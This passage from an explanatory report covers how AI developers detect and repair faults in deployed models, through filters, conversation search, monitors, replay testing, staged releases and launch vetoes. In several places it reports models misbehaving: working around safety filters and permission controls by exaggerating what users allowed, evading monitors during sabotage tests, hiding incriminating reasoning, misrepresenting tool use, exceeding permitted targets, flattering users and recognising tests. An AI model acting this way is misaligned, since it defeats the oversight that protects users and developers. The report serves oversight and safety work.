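Filters also catch some harmless requests. When software firms used Claude Fable 5 through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the firm had arranged for another model to answer. Changes to a model's instructions are limited in a different way. A developer sets the instructions in its own chatbot, but a firm using the API usually writes its own. A repair like OpenAI's overnight change to ChatGPT's instructions in April 2025 might therefore never reach a hospital's drafting assistant built on the API.

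Retraining can replace one fault with another. According to its system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model, Claude Sonnet 5 flattered users and invented facts much less often than its predecessor, but was slightly more likely to discourage or lecture them. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that reducing flattery caused the discouragement. But a developer that tested only for flattery would have seen only the improvement. A developer fixing the ointment fault should also check that the retrained model doesn't invent allergies or refuse to recommend any ointment.

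Customers need to know what has changed so that they can test the new version in their own software. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to test a new model using records of an agent's past work. The new model receives the same tool results as the old one, and the customer checks whether it reaches the same conclusions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that tested its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes and revealed errors in how the agents used tools.

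In the test, the company used imitations of tools that could change real records, so the test could miss faults in the real systems behind those tools. A records-software firm would likewise miss the omitted allergy page if it tested its assistant only on imitation charts with no missing pages.

A deadline can speed up a repair. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give software maintainers 30 days to work on serious flaws before it publishes the details. Retraining a model may take longer than 30 days, so its developer would probably need to add a temporary filter first.

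### Searching conversations for a known fault

After confirming a report, the developer needs to know how many other people the fault has affected. Anthropic's Clio can help estimate this without showing staff individual conversations. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), one model summarises what each user asked for, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups with few users or conversations, for example fewer than 50. Another model then rates each group's description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper is about how to extract private information from such a system, so these steps can't be assumed to guarantee privacy.

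Discarding small groups protects people with unusual problems but also hides rare faults. If only 30 people asked about a wound and mentioned an allergy, their group would be discarded. Summaries of requests also don't separate good answers from dangerous answers to the same question. To find the few people who received bad advice, a developer would need a narrower search and permission to read some of the conversations.

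Other monitors look for particular kinds of misbehaviour. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos 5.1, monitors caught it working around safety filters or faulty permission controls, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had allowed. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, including when customers use the model. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating thoughts in its reasoning, which the monitors read.

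### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also test a new model on conversations people had with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model searched the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted cases of 20 known kinds. After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates in real use.

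Replaying real conversations addresses two weaknesses of ordinary tests. Testers don't have to imagine what users will ask, and the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

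When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For prohibited content, it was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, where many of the rates had hardly changed, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

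The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real one, and have since corrected some of these differences. Replay would still have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This was the only significant new misbehaviour Williams and colleagues knew of in the period, so they could test only once whether replay finds unfamiliar faults.

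Replay would probably not have caught the ointment fault. The ChatGPT data excluded conversations that came through the API, came from business accounts or had files attached, so it would not have included a hospital's drafts. Even if OpenAI had included them, the marking model would have had only the text, which didn't mention the allergy. Replay can also miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

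Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may take an action the old model never took, such as opening a file or sending a message. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model shown real and imitation work and asked which was real chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator past responses, the relevant code and other information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

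OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given its programming agent Codex, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also turned the Hugging Face break-in into a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI, Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a good example of a report becoming a lasting check on later models. But Astra might still exceed its limits in situations unlike the test, and OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model reliable everywhere.

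### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release gives a small group access first, so that faults affect fewer people while the developer looks for them. Developers already do this, mainly to prevent misuse. According to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), OpenAI restricted its own staff's use of GPT-6 Astra, then initially limited access to selected organisations. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards, for a few trusted partners.

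A developer learns more about common faults than rare ones from the first stage of a release. Suppose people will eventually use a model ten million times a day and report 1% of its failures, as in the earlier example about sharing reports. The developer starts with 1% of this use, or 100,000 uses a day.

| How often the model fails | Failures a day in the first stage | Average wait for one report | Failures a day after full release |
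|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 100 | 1 day | 10,000 |
| Once in a million uses | 0.1 | 1,000 days | 10 |

A week in the first stage should expose the common fault before it reaches most users, but the rare one will almost certainly go unnoticed. Which faults are found also depends on who gets the model first. Mythos 5 went first to partners in Project Glasswing, who look for security flaws. They may learn a great deal about how the model handles code, but they are unlikely to ask it about a sore wound. A developer that wants to learn about medical faults needs some hospitals in the first group, with staff who have time to check the drafts and a way to report what happens to patients.

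### A budget for harm

Even with better tests and smaller first stages, a company has to decide how to respond to bad news. One possible rule is a harm budget, modelled on Google's error budget. The developer would limit how much harm its model may cause in three months and stop releasing new features once the model reached that limit. No AI company has announced such a budget.

The budget would need to give more weight to more serious harm. A developer might count a rash as 1 point, a hospital stay as 100 and a death as 10,000, and halt new features once the total reached 1,000. Ten hospital stays or one death would be enough to halt them.

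The rule must also distinguish new features from repairs. When Google stops changing a service that has run out of its error budget, the service usually becomes more stable, but a harmful model keeps causing harm until somebody changes it. The rule would therefore have to allow repairs and, for serious faults, require the developer to restore an older version or withdraw the model.

Counting reports is too slow for rare and severe harm. Suppose a model used ten million times a day contributes to one death in every 100 million uses, or one every ten days. If people connect only 1% of these deaths with the model and report them, the developer will wait 1,000 days on average for the first report, by which time about 100 people will have died. Even with perfect reporting, the budget would halt releases only after the first death.

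Budgets work even less well for catastrophes. If a model has a 1% chance of causing one in any year, its budget will look untouched in 99 years out of 100. Developers need to act instead on warning signs, such as near misses, results from replay and agents that break through a control. For example, when OpenAI staff saw agents using forbidden internet access in May 2026, the company could have counted that against its budget. For dangers that could kill many people, requiring a model to pass certain tests before release makes more sense than any budget.

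A budget based on reports would also reward a developer for receiving fewer of them. Instead, outside reviewers could check a random sample of conversations and estimate the total number of harmful ones, which would count against the budget. A developer would then not benefit from having a poor complaints form. This would work only for harm that is common enough to appear in a sample and visible in the text.

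### Who answers alarms and who can stop a launch

Another proposal is for the researchers who train models to take turns on incident duty, as Amazon's developers do. They might recognise causes that other staff would miss, such as a training reward that taught agents to get around obstacles. OpenAI does part of this, since its internal monitors alert people who can stop a model's work. But no AI company has said publicly that it requires the researchers who trained a model to take turns on incident duty.

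Evidence from ordinary software suggests that being on call isn't enough to make people record what they learn. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) studied eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services, from the team that developed the software. An AI assistant helped them diagnose problems using the team's runbook, a guide to known faults and repairs. In the first eight weeks, the engineers received 77 alerts and requests and made 28 changes to the runbook. The assistant then began suggesting changes after each case, but the engineers still made fewer than one change per case.

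Not every alert needs a new instruction, and one fault can set off several alerts. But the engineers gave updating the guides a lower priority than active problems, and researchers on incident duty would probably do the same. Fixing a model through training would take much longer than changing a guide, so the researchers would need time for it after their shift, when they aren't working toward the next model's deadline.

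The third proposal is to let safety staff stop a launch. Companies already have some similar rules. OpenAI's Astra-based models must pass behavioural tests before staff can use them internally, and the company paused work that did not meet its new safeguards. OpenAI says it restarted a large training run, which it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in, only on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. In 2024 it gave a board committee the authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

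None of this necessarily gives the people who test a model the power to stop its launch themselves. A board committee may hear about a tester's doubts late or not at all, and managers under pressure to launch may decide that a failed test doesn't matter. As far as public documents show, an independent veto for safety staff is still a proposal. In the GPT-4o case, a veto could have helped the expert testers who felt that the model was slightly off, but only if they were allowed to use it because of a vague doubt.

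People with a veto may also use it too often, because they are blamed for a dangerous model but get little credit for a useful one. A short, automatic delay would limit the harm from overuse. Suppose any senior tester could hold a launch for two days, and the delay cost the company $4 million. If one warning in 20 proved right and stopping the launch prevented $200 million in harm, each delay would prevent $10 million in harm on average. After two days, the testers would have to present evidence, and an executive who overruled them would have to explain why in writing.

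### Repairs to open-weight models

All of these rules become weaker once people can download a model. Its publisher can release a corrected version, but each organisation that runs a copy has to hear about it and decide to install it. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a released fix for ordinary software may not be widely installed. Organisations have another reason to delay updating a model, since a new version may change thousands of answers that were already satisfactory.

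Many users also adapt a model by training it further on their own data. They would lose that work if they replaced their file with the corrected model, so they have to repeat the training on the new version and test the result. If the publisher instead supplies a filter as a separate program, users can leave it out.

The publisher should therefore tell users which versions have the fault, how to test for it and what they can do before they update. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for many customers are especially worth contacting, because each can install a correction for all its customers. A mailing list for safety notices could reach some other users without the publisher collecting their conversations.

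Open weights make parts of a repair easier. A hospital can keep the exact model that produced a dangerous draft, and any researcher with a copy can try to reproduce the fault. With a hosted model, the developer may have replaced that version before the investigation begins. A hospital with skilled staff can also add its own filter or retrain the open model without waiting for the publisher.

Since the publisher can't recall copies, finding faults before release matters more than for a hosted model. A publisher without conversations of its own can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to reveal some common problems, though Williams and colleagues tested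 only OpenAI's models, and the WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT users.

A publisher could also host the model on its own servers for several months and release the weights only after fixing the faults it finds. During that time it could read reports, watch for unexpected uses and update the model for everyone at once. Users who need to run the model on their own computers would have to wait, and competitors might publish first. The delay would help most if the early users resembled the later ones, for example by including hospitals that plan to connect the model to their own records.
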